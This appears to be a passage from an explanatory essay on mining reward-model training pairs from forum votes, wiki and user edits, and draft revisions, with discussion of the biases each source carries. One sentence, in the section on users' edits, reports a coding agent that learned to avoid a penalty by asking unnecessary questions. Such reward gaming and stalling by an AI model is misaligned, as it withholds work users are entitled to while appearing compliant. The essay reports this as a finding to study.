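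Answer length is an example of how a reward model picks up a preference from voters. In most of the pairs, the chosen answer is the longer one. Very early in training, the model ranked 82 per cent of these pairs correctly, but only 57 per cent of the pairs in which the shorter answer had won. Accuracy on the first group then hardly changed, while accuracy on the second rose by the same amount with each doubling of the data. The model first learned to prefer longer answers, and then slowly learned what else mattered. Its choices also followed length more closely than the votes did. A reward model can thus exaggerate a preference that voters have, especially if the model is small or has seen little data.

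As training went on, the models relied less on length, and the average length of the responses they picked as the best of 256 fell. The 72-billion model also picked shorter responses than the 7-billion one. Whether this is an improvement depends on the benchmark. On Arena Hard, where an AI judge is told to value concise answers, the 72-billion model kept improving up to about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is told only to pick the best output and scores tend to rise with length, it peaked after 0.6 million.

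Training on the vote pairs also helped prepare models for training on labelled comparisons. The team trained the WorldPM models further on three labelled datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. With the smallest dataset, starting from WorldPM raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a code test from 60.8 to 69.3 per cent. With the largest, it raised accuracy on the code test only from 72.2 to 73.5 per cent, and lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 87.8 to 86.2 per cent. Results on safety were mixed. In reinforcement learning, using a reward model that started from WorldPM raised the policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on the company's own code benchmark and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing.

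Wang and colleagues also tested whether forum votes are noisy. They used an existing reward model to find the Stack Exchange pairs where it disagreed with the voters, and trained a new model on those pairs alone. They reasoned that if the votes in these pairs were random, the new model should learn little. Instead, it ranked only 16 to 20 per cent of RewardBench's pairs correctly, so it had learned nearly the reverse of the benchmark's rankings. They concluded that developers should treat such votes as genuine preferences, not noise.

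That conclusion doesn't follow. Even if every vote were random, the existing reward model would still split the pairs into those that match its scores and those that reverse them, and a new model trained on the reversed pairs would learn to score the opposite way. The experiment therefore can't distinguish noise from preference. It does show that a developer who filters votes with a reward model is mostly replacing the voters' preferences with that model's scores, which the team also warns about.

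### Whether readers saw both answers

Older answers have an advantage because they have had more time to collect votes. *Promotion of Answer Value Measurement with Domain Effects in Community Question Answering* (2019) grouped Quora answers by age, from one week to five weeks, and found that the highest vote totals grew with age. It included only answers with more than ten upvotes, so its results don't cover the many answers that few people ever see.

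An answer's position on the page also matters. Until August 2009, Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores in order of age. It then switched to random order, which let researchers compare how similar answers did in different positions. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that readers were up to 30 per cent more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. This advantage grew with the number of answers. An earlier analysis of the same change, which pooled all the questions, found no significant effect.

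This matters for mining because a question with ten answers can supply 45 pairs, while a question with two can supply only one. A rule that uses every possible pair will therefore take the most pairs from the pages where position has the most influence.

*The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) compared predictors of readers' choices on Stack Exchange for questions with 2 to 20 answers. The strongest were an answer's place on the page and its share of all the words there. A long answer may be more informative or may just fill more of the screen. The answerer's reputation, the number of links and the ease of reading mattered little.

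Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, reach a different conclusion about reputation. Good answers rise to the top, so a plain comparison can't separate the effect of first place from the effect of quality. They therefore used instruments, which are variables that change something such as an answer's position and affect its votes only through that change. They estimated that ordinary regression understates the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9, and the effect of an author's gold badge by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. They also found that badges sway voters more than the reputation score does, which may explain part of the disagreement. Data can't fully confirm that an instrument affects votes only in the intended way, so their estimates rest partly on the argument that it does.

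### A control for timing

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built from Reddit, contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 communities where people ask questions, such as askculinary and legaladvice. To control for the head start that earlier comments get in collecting votes, a comment counts as the better of a pair only if it has the higher score and was posted later.

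Suppose one comment appears at nine o'clock and ends with 50 points, and another appears at eleven and ends with 80. SHP keeps the pair because the later comment scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. If the nine o'clock comment had the 80 points, its lead might come from its two extra hours, so SHP would drop the pair. Neither Askell and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues describe such a control.

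The control is sensible, but a very small time difference can satisfy it. In an example from *SHP-2*, a later version with 4.8 million pairs, someone asks how to take raspberries apart down to the seeds. The chosen comment, with 340 points, suggests an enzyme. The rejected one, with 166, explains how raspberry stains fade from fabric. The enzyme comment was posted two seconds after the other, so the timing doesn't help explain why it won, though the voters seem to have been right here.

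The control also removes only the initial advantage. If a late comment gets a few quick votes and overtakes an older one, it moves up the page, and the rest of its lead may be due to its better position.

As a side effect, the chosen comment is never the earlier one. Late commenters can read what others have written and correct it, borrow from it or joke about it. If late comments differ from early ones in such ways, the difference is a confound, and a reward model may learn to prefer features typical of late comments. One could check for this by testing whether a model can predict from the text alone which comment came later.

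The Stanford team also warns that the chosen comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources. Every comment has at least one net upvote, so the dataset contains few examples of really bad behaviour, and the team advises against using it to teach a model to avoid harm.

### Whether readers vote independently

Comments with many votes tend to get more, which could be because people follow earlier votes or just because the comments are good. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on a news site where users vote on comments. They randomly gave some comments an artificial upvote and others an artificial downvote, and left most untreated as controls, so the groups were equally good on average. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

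The next person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up. The effect accumulated, raising these comments' final ratings by 25 per cent on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect overall, because some users copied them and others corrected them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the same kind of people voted differently when a comment had extra votes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion and not only a change in who voted.

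An effect of this size can easily reverse the preference in a pair. A comment that would have ended with 40 points ends with 50, so it ranks above a comment with 45.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, found different results on Reddit itself. They cast random votes on 93,019 posts and, separately, on comments, and recorded the scores four days later. A single upvote raised a post's final score by 11 per cent on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5 per cent. Vote rules usually pair comments, and for these an upvote had no significant effect on the average score, while a downvote lowered it by 37 per cent.

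The comment result needs some caution. A few comments have enormous scores, which makes averages unstable. The group sizes are also far too uneven to be chance. Each comment had the same chance of an upvote, a downvote or no vote, so the 96,486 comments should have split into three groups of about 32,000, but the groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952. Comments probably dropped out of some groups more often than others, and if the missing comments were unusual, the estimate is off. The two experiments agree that early votes influence later ones but disagree on whether upvotes or downvotes matter more.

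Herding doesn't cancel out over many pairs, because the first voters aren't a random sample of readers. They are the people who read comments soon after they appear, and if they like quick jokes, herding gives their taste more weight than their numbers would. Herding also varied by subject in the 2013 experiment, appearing in stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about IT, economics or general news. A reward model trained on such votes would then reflect early voters' taste more on politics than on IT.

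Dev and colleagues describe GuessTheKarma, an online game that collected independent judgments on 400 pairs of Reddit images from people who couldn't see the votes. The Reddit scores were not very good predictors of which image people preferred. Votes on answers at a programming site may do better than votes on images, because a reader can check some answers by trying them.

A common remedy is to use only pairs with a wide vote margin. The Stanford team found that a model trained on cooking pairs did better when the chosen comment had at least twice the score of the other and no thread supplied more than five pairs. Wang and colleagues concluded that the margin makes no difference, but in their results the effect depends on the benchmark. Training on pairs that differ by one or two votes gave 79.9 per cent on RewardBench, against 85.2 for pairs that differ by eleven or more. On RM-Bench,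 the close pairs did better, at 75.2 against 71.1. Filtering by margin may therefore change what a reward model learns without making it better or worse overall.

### What voters reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used an automated method to find recurring differences between the two responses in a pair and test which ones predict the choice. One of their seven datasets was the Reddit part of Stanford's collection. They kept only pairs in which the chosen comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other, and removed questions with an objectively correct answer. The table shows some of the results. The middle column is the change in a comment's chance of being chosen when it has the feature, with length held constant.

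| Feature of the comment | Change in win rate | Share of pairs where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Short, direct advice with no request for clarification | +31% | 19% |
| Long explanation or personal anecdote | +29% | 20% |
| Anecdote or encouragement in place of actionable guidance | +10% | 18% |
| Definitive, unqualified answer | +8% | 12% |
| Slang or informal language | +7% | 10% |
| No measurements, exact data or links | +7% | 10% |
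| Joke or one-liner in place of detailed guidance | +3% | 11% |
| Brief reply without substance | −12% | 8% |

The head start of early comments can't explain these preferences, because Stanford's timing control had already removed it. Narrow margins can't explain them either. Only 12 of the 25 features that the method found on Reddit were statistically significant, however, and an effect as small as the one for jokes could be chance. A separate check supports the joke effect. When a language model judged which of two comments was more flippant, across 10,000 pairs, flippant jokes again raised the chance of winning on Reddit. They lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which paid annotators compared chatbot replies.

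The descriptions are also only approximate. Voters seem to reward both short advice and long explanations, which may mean that they like answers that are either brief or thorough, or that a short label doesn't quite capture what the method measured. The results are correlations, so slang may only go along with something else that voters like, but a reward model would learn to favour slang either way.

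Several of these preferences are clearly value judgments. Someone whose dog has just died may want another owner's story more than a list of steps, while someone whose dog has just eaten chocolate wants the steps. The vote total is the same whichever of them asks next. Preferring answers without caveats is a matter of taste only when the confidence is justified. Leaving out measurements and links makes a comment easier to read but harder to check.

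Reddit's voters were also quite predictable. A reward model trained on their choices scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That was higher than the score on any of the four datasets of paid or volunteer comparisons that Movva and colleagues plotted beside it. Keeping only pairs with wide vote margins must account for some of this. Still, the score suggests that the filtered votes mostly reflect consistent taste rather than chance.

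A reward model trained on votes can't learn a preference about something that never differs within the pairs. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, trained a small reward model on Stack Exchange upvotes alone. It gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. On a set of human comparisons, it was right 51 per cent of the time, while always picking the longer answer would have been right 57 per cent. Both answers in a vote pair respond to the same question, so the model had not been trained on off-topic answers. The team then added pairs in which the rejected text was an answer to a related question. On a test that mixed real answers with such decoys, the model's score for placing a real answer near the top rose from 31 to 64 out of 100.

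WorldPM's models learned to spot off-topic responses without any such pairs, so scale can apparently make up for some of this. They were up to 300 times as large as Rosset and colleagues' model, which had about 220 million parameters.

### Who votes and who is absent

*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) roughly estimates that only 0.25 per cent of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view, though its data don't show this directly. There is little reason to think voters resemble other readers, so low turnout may bias the scores as well as add noise. Someone who finds an answer through a search engine and uses it has the best evidence of whether it worked, but usually doesn't vote. Reddit's users as a whole are disproportionately male and from rich, Western, English-speaking countries, as the Stanford team notes.

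Many questions are also missing. Most Stack Exchange questions have only one reply, and many replies have no upvotes, so obscure questions rarely produce a pair. SHP leans further toward popular posts, because its collection began with the highest-scoring posts in each community and a search for similar ones. It was capped at 50 comments per post, but 50 comments can still form 1,225 pairs, while two form at most one.

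Nobody chose the resulting weighting on purpose. SHP has 47,647 pairs from askbaking and 3,541 from askhistorians, where moderators expect answers to cite sources. It has more than twice as many pairs from asksciencefiction, where people discuss how invented worlds work, as from askscience. Unless the developer changes the proportions, a reward model trained on the whole set gets about thirteen baking pairs for every history pair.

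Reddit votes influenced language models even before developers used them to make preference pairs. OpenAI collected the training text for its 2019 model GPT-2 from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, net votes). It later trained a filter to select web text for GPT-3, using this collection among its examples of good text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher ratings to articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its ratings also didn't correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

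### Whether one site's votes are a world preference

Wang and colleagues call what their models learn "world preference", meaning a single representation of human preferences. Their best argument for the name is that a model trained only on the mathematics site did about as well on general tests as one trained on the whole network. Programming, mathematics and the remaining 170 or so sites all gave similar results. They conclude that human preferences don't depend on the subject.

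The mathematics and programming sites cover different subjects, but they share a voting system, a set of customs and presumably many users. Comparing Stack Exchange with Reddit and Quora is a better test of whether preferences are universal, and in that comparison the reward models came out quite different. The Stanford team warns that even within Reddit, a model trained on cooking questions will do poorly on questions about cars. The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, because the Stanford team worked with smaller models and tested them on votes, while Wang and colleagues mostly tested theirs on benchmarks.

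Calling the text with more votes "better" is most defensible for correctness. Nearly everyone wants an answer without planted errors, and training on more votes helped on tests of that kind. The label is much less defensible for length, tone, or the choice between comfort and instructions, where training on more Stack Exchange votes brought the models no closer to what other people chose. The team also picked Stack Exchange because it scored best on existing benchmarks, so the people who wrote those benchmarks helped decide whose votes would represent everyone's preferences.

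## When the revised text is taken as better

A mining rule that marks the revised text as better assumes that the reviser was trying to improve it for the developer's intended readers, and that the attempt worked. But people revise for many different reasons. An edit still seems like better evidence of quality than a vote, because the reviser has read at least part of the text and made the effort to change it. The two versions also share a subject and most of their words, so they avoid many of the differences found between two forum answers.

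How safe it is to assume that the revised text is better depends largely on who revised it. On Wikipedia, another member of the community revises the text and may have a different idea of what the article should be. With a writing assistant, the user who asked for the draft revises it. The author usually revises a scientific paper, often under pressure from reviewers.

### Edits that a community keeps or undoes

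A change to a Wikipedia article normally appears at once, and any user can then revert it, restoring the earlier wording. *HelloFresh* (Franzmeyer, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2024) reports that users made around 7 million edits in January 2024 and reverted about 300,000 of them. A rule that counted every unreverted edit as an improvement would accept about 96 per cent of these edits, including those that nobody ever checked and some bad ones that a later editor rewrote instead of reverting.

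*HelloFresh* is a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell which edits the community kept, and it uses a stricter rule. An edit counts as accepted only if the paragraph it changed then stays the same while people make at least N other edits to the article, where

N = 2 + (number of paragraphs in the article) / 10

In an article of 40 paragraphs, an edit counts as accepted only if the new wording survives six further edits. A reverted edit counts as rejected only if the restored paragraph also stays unchanged. The team discards all other edits, along with very small changes. They chose the formula by trying values and inspecting the results. They built the labels to test models, but a developer could turn them into preference pairs by choosing the new wording for accepted edits and the old wording for rejected ones.

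Treating a paragraph as better because it survived later edits to the article assumes that somebody would have changed it if it were wrong. But an edit elsewhere in the article only shows that somebody opened the page. If fans update a football club's latest result six times, a false claim about the club's founding survives all six edits, though perhaps none of the fans read that far.

A version's survival can also reflect its editor's persistence. While two editors argue over a passage, the wording keeps changing and the rule discards it. Once one of them gives up, the other's version survives and counts as accepted. Standing also matters, because editing rights on Wikipedia depend partly on how long someone has been an editor and how many edits they have made, and only more senior users can change the most disputed pages. A single person can revert an edit, whereas the notes that users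 of the social network X attach to misleading posts, which the benchmark also covers, appear only if enough people with differing voting records find them helpful.

Survival can still be partly predicted from the text. The best language model in the benchmark reached 90 per cent precision on Wikipedia edits, meaning the community had kept nine in ten of the edits it approved. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, since half the edits in the test set had been kept. However, a model had to find only a fifth of the kept edits to qualify for this comparison, so the result may mainly reflect easy cases.

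### Who gets an edit accepted

Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's programming site, records judgments on edits more directly. Users with fewer than 2,000 reputation points can only suggest edits to other people's posts, and reviewers vote on the suggestions. Two approvals usually apply the edit, and two rejections discard it. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) compares 3.3 million accepted suggestions with 609,000 rejected ones on 35 features of the edit, the post and the editor.

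Accepted and rejected edits differed most in the share of the editor's earlier suggestions that reviewers had accepted, which averaged 0.72 for accepted edits and 0.50 for rejected ones. The effect size was 0.38, meaning that in a random pair of one accepted and one rejected edit, the accepted edit is 38 percentage points more likely to come from the editor with the higher acceptance rate than from the one with the lower rate. Rejected edits tended to be larger, but the effect of size was at most 0.16. Eight measures of whether the edit made the post easier to read had effects of 0.03 or less.

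The study doesn't establish that reviewers judge the editor rather than the edit. Editors with no earlier suggestions received a rate of zero, so the rate partly reflects whether an editor is new. The averages also suggest this. Editors whose suggestions were accepted had made an average of 58 earlier suggestions, of which reviewers had rejected 10 per cent. Those whose suggestions were rejected had made 34, of which reviewers had rejected 14 per cent. The two groups therefore differed more in experience than in the share of their earlier suggestions rejected. Experienced editors may get more edits accepted because they make better ones, because they know the site's customs, or because reviewers trust them. The text features are also crude, and none measures whether a correction to code is right.

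Under all three explanations, the accepted texts come disproportionately from people who already know the site's customs. A reward model trained on the mined pairs may therefore learn those customs along with anything more general.

Rejection is also a poor sign that an edit made the text worse. Shanto and colleagues examined 690 rejected edits by hand. About a quarter introduced something incorrect or harmful, and a fifth misused the edit box, for instance to ask a question. Slightly more than half were harmless changes, mostly to formatting, that added too little. On a busy site, a reviewer can reasonably reject such an edit as not worth making, but a mining rule would record the unformatted post as better than the formatted one. One contributor protested on the site's discussion board that the rejected formatting had made a post easier to read, and many readers might agree.

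Some rejections don't involve a judgment. In the raw data, 147,453 rejections, nearly one in five, happened because two people were editing the same post at once. Shanto and colleagues removed these, but a developer who looked only for the word "rejected" would have kept them.

Most of these problems are easier to handle when the editor gives a reason for the change. Askell and colleagues used only those Wikipedia reversals where the editor suspected vandalism, which leaves out quarrels over emphasis and edits that were just pointless. However, a reward model trained on these pairs learns mostly to recognise gross damage, and little about which of two competent paragraphs is better.

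### Edits by the person who asked for the draft

When a user edits an email drafted by an assistant and sends it, the company that runs the assistant may have both versions. A mining rule can then mark the user's version as chosen and the draft as rejected. This assumes that users change drafts into what they want, which is more plausible than the corresponding assumption about Wikipedia because the user knows what the email is for and is affected by the result.

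Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a developer can read the same record in three ways. The edited text can serve as an example to imitate. The two versions can form a preference pair. Or the amount of editing can serve as a cost, which training then tries to reduce. They worked out when each of these succeeds, starting from an assumption about users that they call the balance equation:

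q(B | A) / q(A | B) = π*(B) / π*(A)

Here q(B | A) is the chance that a user who receives draft A turns it into B, and π*(A) is the chance that the ideal policy would write A. The ideal policy minimizes expected editing while staying close to the original model. The assumption is that if this policy would write B four times as often as A, users turn A into B four times as often as they turn B into A. Pairs of drafts and edits then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and a text's score rises as the expected amount of editing falls, so "better" in this theory means that users would change the text less.

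The balance equation can fail because some edits take more work than others. Cutting a paragraph is much faster than writing one, so users may trim drafts that are slightly too long but put up with drafts that are slightly too short. Their edits would then exaggerate how much they like brevity, and a reward model trained on those edits will learn the exaggerated preference.

The pairs also depend on which model wrote the drafts. An assistant might answer a certain request with a long email 30 per cent of the time and a short one 10 per cent of the time. If users turn one in five of each kind into the other, 6 per cent of the requests lead to a long-to-short edit and 2 per cent to a short-to-long edit. The short email is then the chosen text in three quarters of these pairs, even though users changed both kinds at the same rate.

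The lesson is sound for this assistant because it now writes the long email three times as often as the other one, and the balance equation implies that it should write them equally often. But a developer who trains a different model on the same pairs may be correcting a habit that model doesn't have.

### What the three readings trade off

Misra and colleagues proved that imitating the edited texts works well if either the users' edits or the original model is close to ideal. Otherwise the model learns to produce half-finished corrections, and more data doesn't remove the error. Preference pairs avoid this problem because a pair records only that the edited text was an improvement, not that it was good enough, but the pairs have to cover the kinds of text that the trained policy might write. Training the model to reduce the predicted amount of editing works best when that amount is easy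 to predict and the original model already produces good texts often enough to learn from.

They tested imitation and preference pairs with a language model in the role of the user. It had hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. A "strong" user corrected everything it disliked, while a "weak" user corrected only part of it each time. The table gives the amount of editing that a strong user made to the trained models' texts, as a fraction of each text's length. (It can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot.)

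| Training | Summaries, edits from strong user | Summaries, edits from weak user | Emails, edits from strong user | Emails, edits from weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did much worse on summaries when the edits came from a user who corrected only part of each text. Training on preference pairs was less sensitive to this, but in one case it left the model worse than no training did. Since no real person made the edits, the experiment can't show whether people's edits satisfy the balance equation.

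Human editors often correct machine translations before publication. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that these corrections are reliable preferences because of how they are made. An editor starts from one translation and deliberately makes a better one, whereas someone comparing two finished translations has to weigh fluency against faithfulness or terminology, and people often disagree about the result.

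When the team trained a model only on the corrected German translations, the uncorrected ones also became more likely, because the two versions are so similar. Adding preference pairs separated their probabilities. On new examples, the untrained model gave the corrected version a higher probability in 58 per cent of cases. Training on corrections raised this to 62 per cent, and then training on preference pairs raised it to about 70 per cent. Translation quality was also generally best with both kinds of training, though the team measured it only with automatic scores.

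The rule that the revised text is better works relatively well for translation, because the source text determines what the translation should mean and the editor's job is to correct errors. But an editor who changes the informal German "du" to the formal "Sie" may be following a client's house style, and a reward model would learn that style as if it were part of translating well.

### What it means to leave a draft alone

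Editors left 57 per cent of the Russian translations in Berger and colleagues' training data unchanged, but only 6 per cent of the German ones. The Russian drafts may have been better, because the Russian texts came from Microsoft Office and the German ones from Wikipedia, and different systems had translated them. The editors may also have worked to different standards. An unchanged draft can't form a preference pair, because both texts are identical. But it counts as a perfect example if a developer trains a model to imitate the final text, and as zero edits if the developer counts edits, so both methods assume that a user who changed nothing approved of the draft.

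Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, provide a test of this. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political questions. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from each person's rating, notes or own text, and the writers had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23 per cent of the time, and mostly in minor ways. The team had planned to analyse how much people edited, but edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that they mainly analysed whether people had edited at all.

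The writers preferred the AI version of the paragraph in 63 per cent of cases and their own in 16 per cent. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better.

But separate readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, thought the writers sounded more confident and more politically extreme in the AI versions. Writers rated how acceptable such effects were on a scale from 0 to 100, giving sounding clearer an average of 81 and sounding more extreme an average of 35. In a follow-up, warning people that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't lead them to edit more.

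People accepted the paragraph as a whole, including the added extremity that most of them said they didn't want. If a developer trains on acceptance, the model can learn to sound extreme because that tends to come with sounding clear and confident. The team found signs of this when they used reward models to pick paragraphs closer to the writer's own stance. This cut the extra extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version also fell from 59 to 49 per cent, so a developer who measured only acceptance would have dropped the fix.

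The people who read a text also have an interest in it, but the record of a user's edits doesn't represent them. In another of the team's experiments, AI paragraphs persuaded readers more than human ones when the AI had greatly changed the impression of the writer, but not when it had changed it little. The participants had little at stake, though, and might edit more carefully before sending something to an employer.

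Even people who edit carefully may stop early. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apologies, where they cared about sounding like themselves. They had to spend at least two minutes on each draft. By an automatic measure of style, editing moved the drafts towards the participants' unaided style, but the edited texts remained closer to AI writing. The participants still rated them just as true to their style as the texts they had written alone.

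Preference pairs have an advantage over imitation when a revision improves a text but leaves some of its faults. Suppose a person edits vows that an AI drafted and leaves in some of the AI's phrasing. The edited vows are closer to the person's style than the draft was, so the order within the pair is right. A model that imitated the edited vows would also learn the remaining AI phrasing.

Programming tools use a similar signal, which is whether a change stays in the code. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes how the company retrains its coding agent on signals from users' sessions. In a live test, the agent's edits persisted 2.28 per cent more often after this training, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These signals are used as rewards, not to form pairs, but they rest on the same assumption that what users leave alone is good. An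 agent can also avoid a penalty by not making an edit. According to a summary by the developer news site daily.dev, the model learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

### Successive drafts by one author

Authors usually know what they are trying to say, and nobody else has to approve their changes. Treating a later draft as better therefore assumes that authors get closer to their aim as they revise. This assumption can fail if they revise to satisfy someone else, or if their aim changes between drafts.

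A pair of drafts also combines many changes. Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026), in *Making Revisions Understandable*, survey research on edit intentions, the reasons people make particular changes. Many of the schemes they review separate surface edits, such as fixing grammar or formatting, from edits that change the meaning. Edits that change the meaning include elaboration, which adds information, and simplification, which removes redundancy or complexity. Elaboration usually lengthens a text and simplification usually shortens it, but a rule that always chooses the later draft counts both as improvements. What a reward model learns about length then depends on which is more common in the archive.

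Two collections of scientific papers give an idea of the mixture. Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2024), in *CASIMIR*, compared successive versions of 15,646 papers from OpenReview, a site that publishes submissions together with their reviews. They sorted 5.2 million edits by intention:

| Intention | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Adding, removing or updating content | 42% |
| Fixing grammar and typing errors | 23% |
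| Adjusting format, such as figures, references and punctuation | 20% |
| Making the language clearer or more professional | 15% |

A program assigned these labels, and it was right about 81 per cent of the time in a sample the team checked. The share for format is probably too high, because errors in converting the files to text can look like format changes.

Grammar fixes are the clearest case in which the later version is better, but they make up less than a quarter of the edits. Changes in content are harder to interpret. A later version may report an experiment that the authors hadn't yet run when they wrote the earlier one. The new version is better because the authors know more, but a reward model is given only the text. It can learn to score texts with more results higher, whether or not the results are real.

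For *Re3*, Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2024) had people label every edit in 314 pairs of original and revised papers. The writers mostly modified or added sentences, and seldom deleted any. They added or deleted whole sentences to change facts or claims, never just to improve the language. If a developer pairs entire papers, the later version will therefore tend to be longer, which gives the reward model an easy feature to learn. Pairing only reworded sentences would avoid much of this, but it would also exclude most of what the writers learned between drafts.

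Reviewers also influence later versions. In a sample of 42 papers, authors carried out more than half of the suggestions that specified both where to change the text and how. They acted less often on vaguer suggestions and general complaints. Many suggestions improve a paper, for example when a reviewer spots a missing control experiment. But authors who want to be published also have reason to add a citation, or weaken a claim they still believe, just because a reviewer asked. The later draft is then more likely to satisfy that reviewer, but it may not be better for other readers.

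### Reward models trained on revisions

Developers train reward models on revised texts, though in the clearest examples they asked someone for the revisions. Meta's *Llama 3* team had annotators compare two responses and, for some prompts, improve the one they preferred. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the edited response ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third, and the reward model learned from all three. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes reward models for writing quality trained on 1,282 AI-written passages and experts' edits of them. These models did better on a writing-quality benchmark than general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. Because the editors in both cases were trying to improve the text, the order of versions is much more trustworthy than in an archive where nobody knows why the text changed.

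A model can also do the rewriting. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked in a response and say why. The model that wrote the response then fixed the disliked passages one at a time. Each revision was paired with the version before it and treated as the chosen text, so 277 responses produced 1,303 pairs.

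Based on human judges' choices, models trained on these pairs had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for models trained on ordinary comparisons. The sample was small, and the true lead could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. Pairing only the original with the final version gave 1612, so most of the gain came from the rewriting rather than the intermediate steps.

The team doubts that every step is an improvement, because a half-revised response may be inconsistent in style or purpose. For example, it might open casually and turn formal where the corrections stop. The annotators agreed moderately on which of two responses was better, but hardly at all on which passages to mark. The team reasonably treats the disagreement over passages as a sign of varied preferences, since nobody had to mark every fault. But it means that each chain of revisions follows one person's complaints.

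The order of versions is a weaker guide to which is better when no person has said what is wrong. In *Refine-n-Judge*, Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers. They warn that a rewrite the model rates as better may not be, and show an example in which the answer grew wordier with each round. So they had the model compare each new version with the previous one and stop when it chose the older one. GPT-4 chose the resulting answers over those from rewriting alone 74 per cent of the time.

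That is fairly good evidence against treating a model's last version as its best. But once a model judges the versions, the pairs no longer count as mined. The same model both rewrites and judges, and models used as judges tend to favour long answers and their own. Cayir and colleagues tried to counter this by swapping the order of the two texts and penalising length. Their main evidence still comes from GPT-4's verdicts, which may have similar biases.

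### A memo that goes through the legal department

The following invented case shows how much a single pair of drafts can contain. An engineer writes to a manager:

"The valve failed in 3 of 40 tests. We have known since March and shipped it anyway. We should recal it now."

The legal department revises the memo before it goes on file:

"In limited testing, some units showed performance variation. The company is reviewing the matter and will consider whether any action is appropriate."

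If the later text is better, this pair teaches a reward model to prefer correct spelling. It also teaches the model to prefer vague quantities to exact ones, to leave out admissions of fault, and to put off recommendations. Both versions have 22 words, so a check on length would find nothing unusual. If a developer reverses the rule and prefers the earlier draft, the reward model learns to be exact and frank, and also to misspell "recall". Different people would object to each version of the rule:

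| What changed | Who would object to preferring the later memo | Who would object to preferring the earlier memo |
|---|---|---|
| The spelling mistake disappeared | Nobody | Almost everybody |
| "3 of 40 tests" became "some units" | Engineers and customers who need the figure to judge the danger | Lawyers who expect to meet the figure in court without its context |
| The admission disappeared | Regulators and anyone the valve has injured | The company's owners, and colleagues who deny that "we" knew |
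| "We should recall it now" became a promise to consider action | Anyone who is still using the valve | A manager who thinks 40 tests are too few to justify a recall |

Only the spelling row has an answer that nearly everyone would accept. The others are mostly value judgments, though facts could settle part of them. For example, the lawyers removed a mistake if the test equipment was faulty or if only one engineer had suspected a problem in March, but they removed a warning if the engineer was right. The two drafts would look the same in each case, so comparing them can't show which is true.

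One such memo would have little effect on a reward model. But if the legal department is the last to revise every memo in an archive, the same softening appears whatever the subject, and more data makes the pattern clearer. A developer who knew about the legal review could exclude the department's changes or use only drafts from before it, but someone who had only the files and their dates would have no reason to do either.

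The developer could also split the pair, as CH-Wang and colleagues do, so that each new pair contains only one change. The corrected spelling would then go into the training data as a separate pair. For the other three changes, someone would still have to decide which version is better, because that can't be determined from the dates on the drafts.

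## When the text that actually came next is taken as better

Two mining rules rely on the order in which texts appeared. The continuation rule applies to documents, and it marks the passage that really followed an opening as chosen and a substitute as rejected. The later-answer rule applies to conversations with a chatbot. When a user objects to an answer and the chatbot tries again, this rule marks the new answer as chosen and the old one as rejected.

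Both rules treat the text that came next as better, but for different reasons. A writer chose the real continuation to suit the opening, so it should fit better than a passage from elsewhere. A user who objects to an answer wants something changed, so the next answer should be closer to what that user wants. Even when these assumptions hold, the chosen text may not be more accurate, or more useful to anyone else.

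### How web pages become comparisons

Fan and colleagues applied the continuation rule to mathematical web pages, as follows:

1. Join the pages into one long stream and cut it every 1,536 tokens.
2. Split each piece into an opening of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024.
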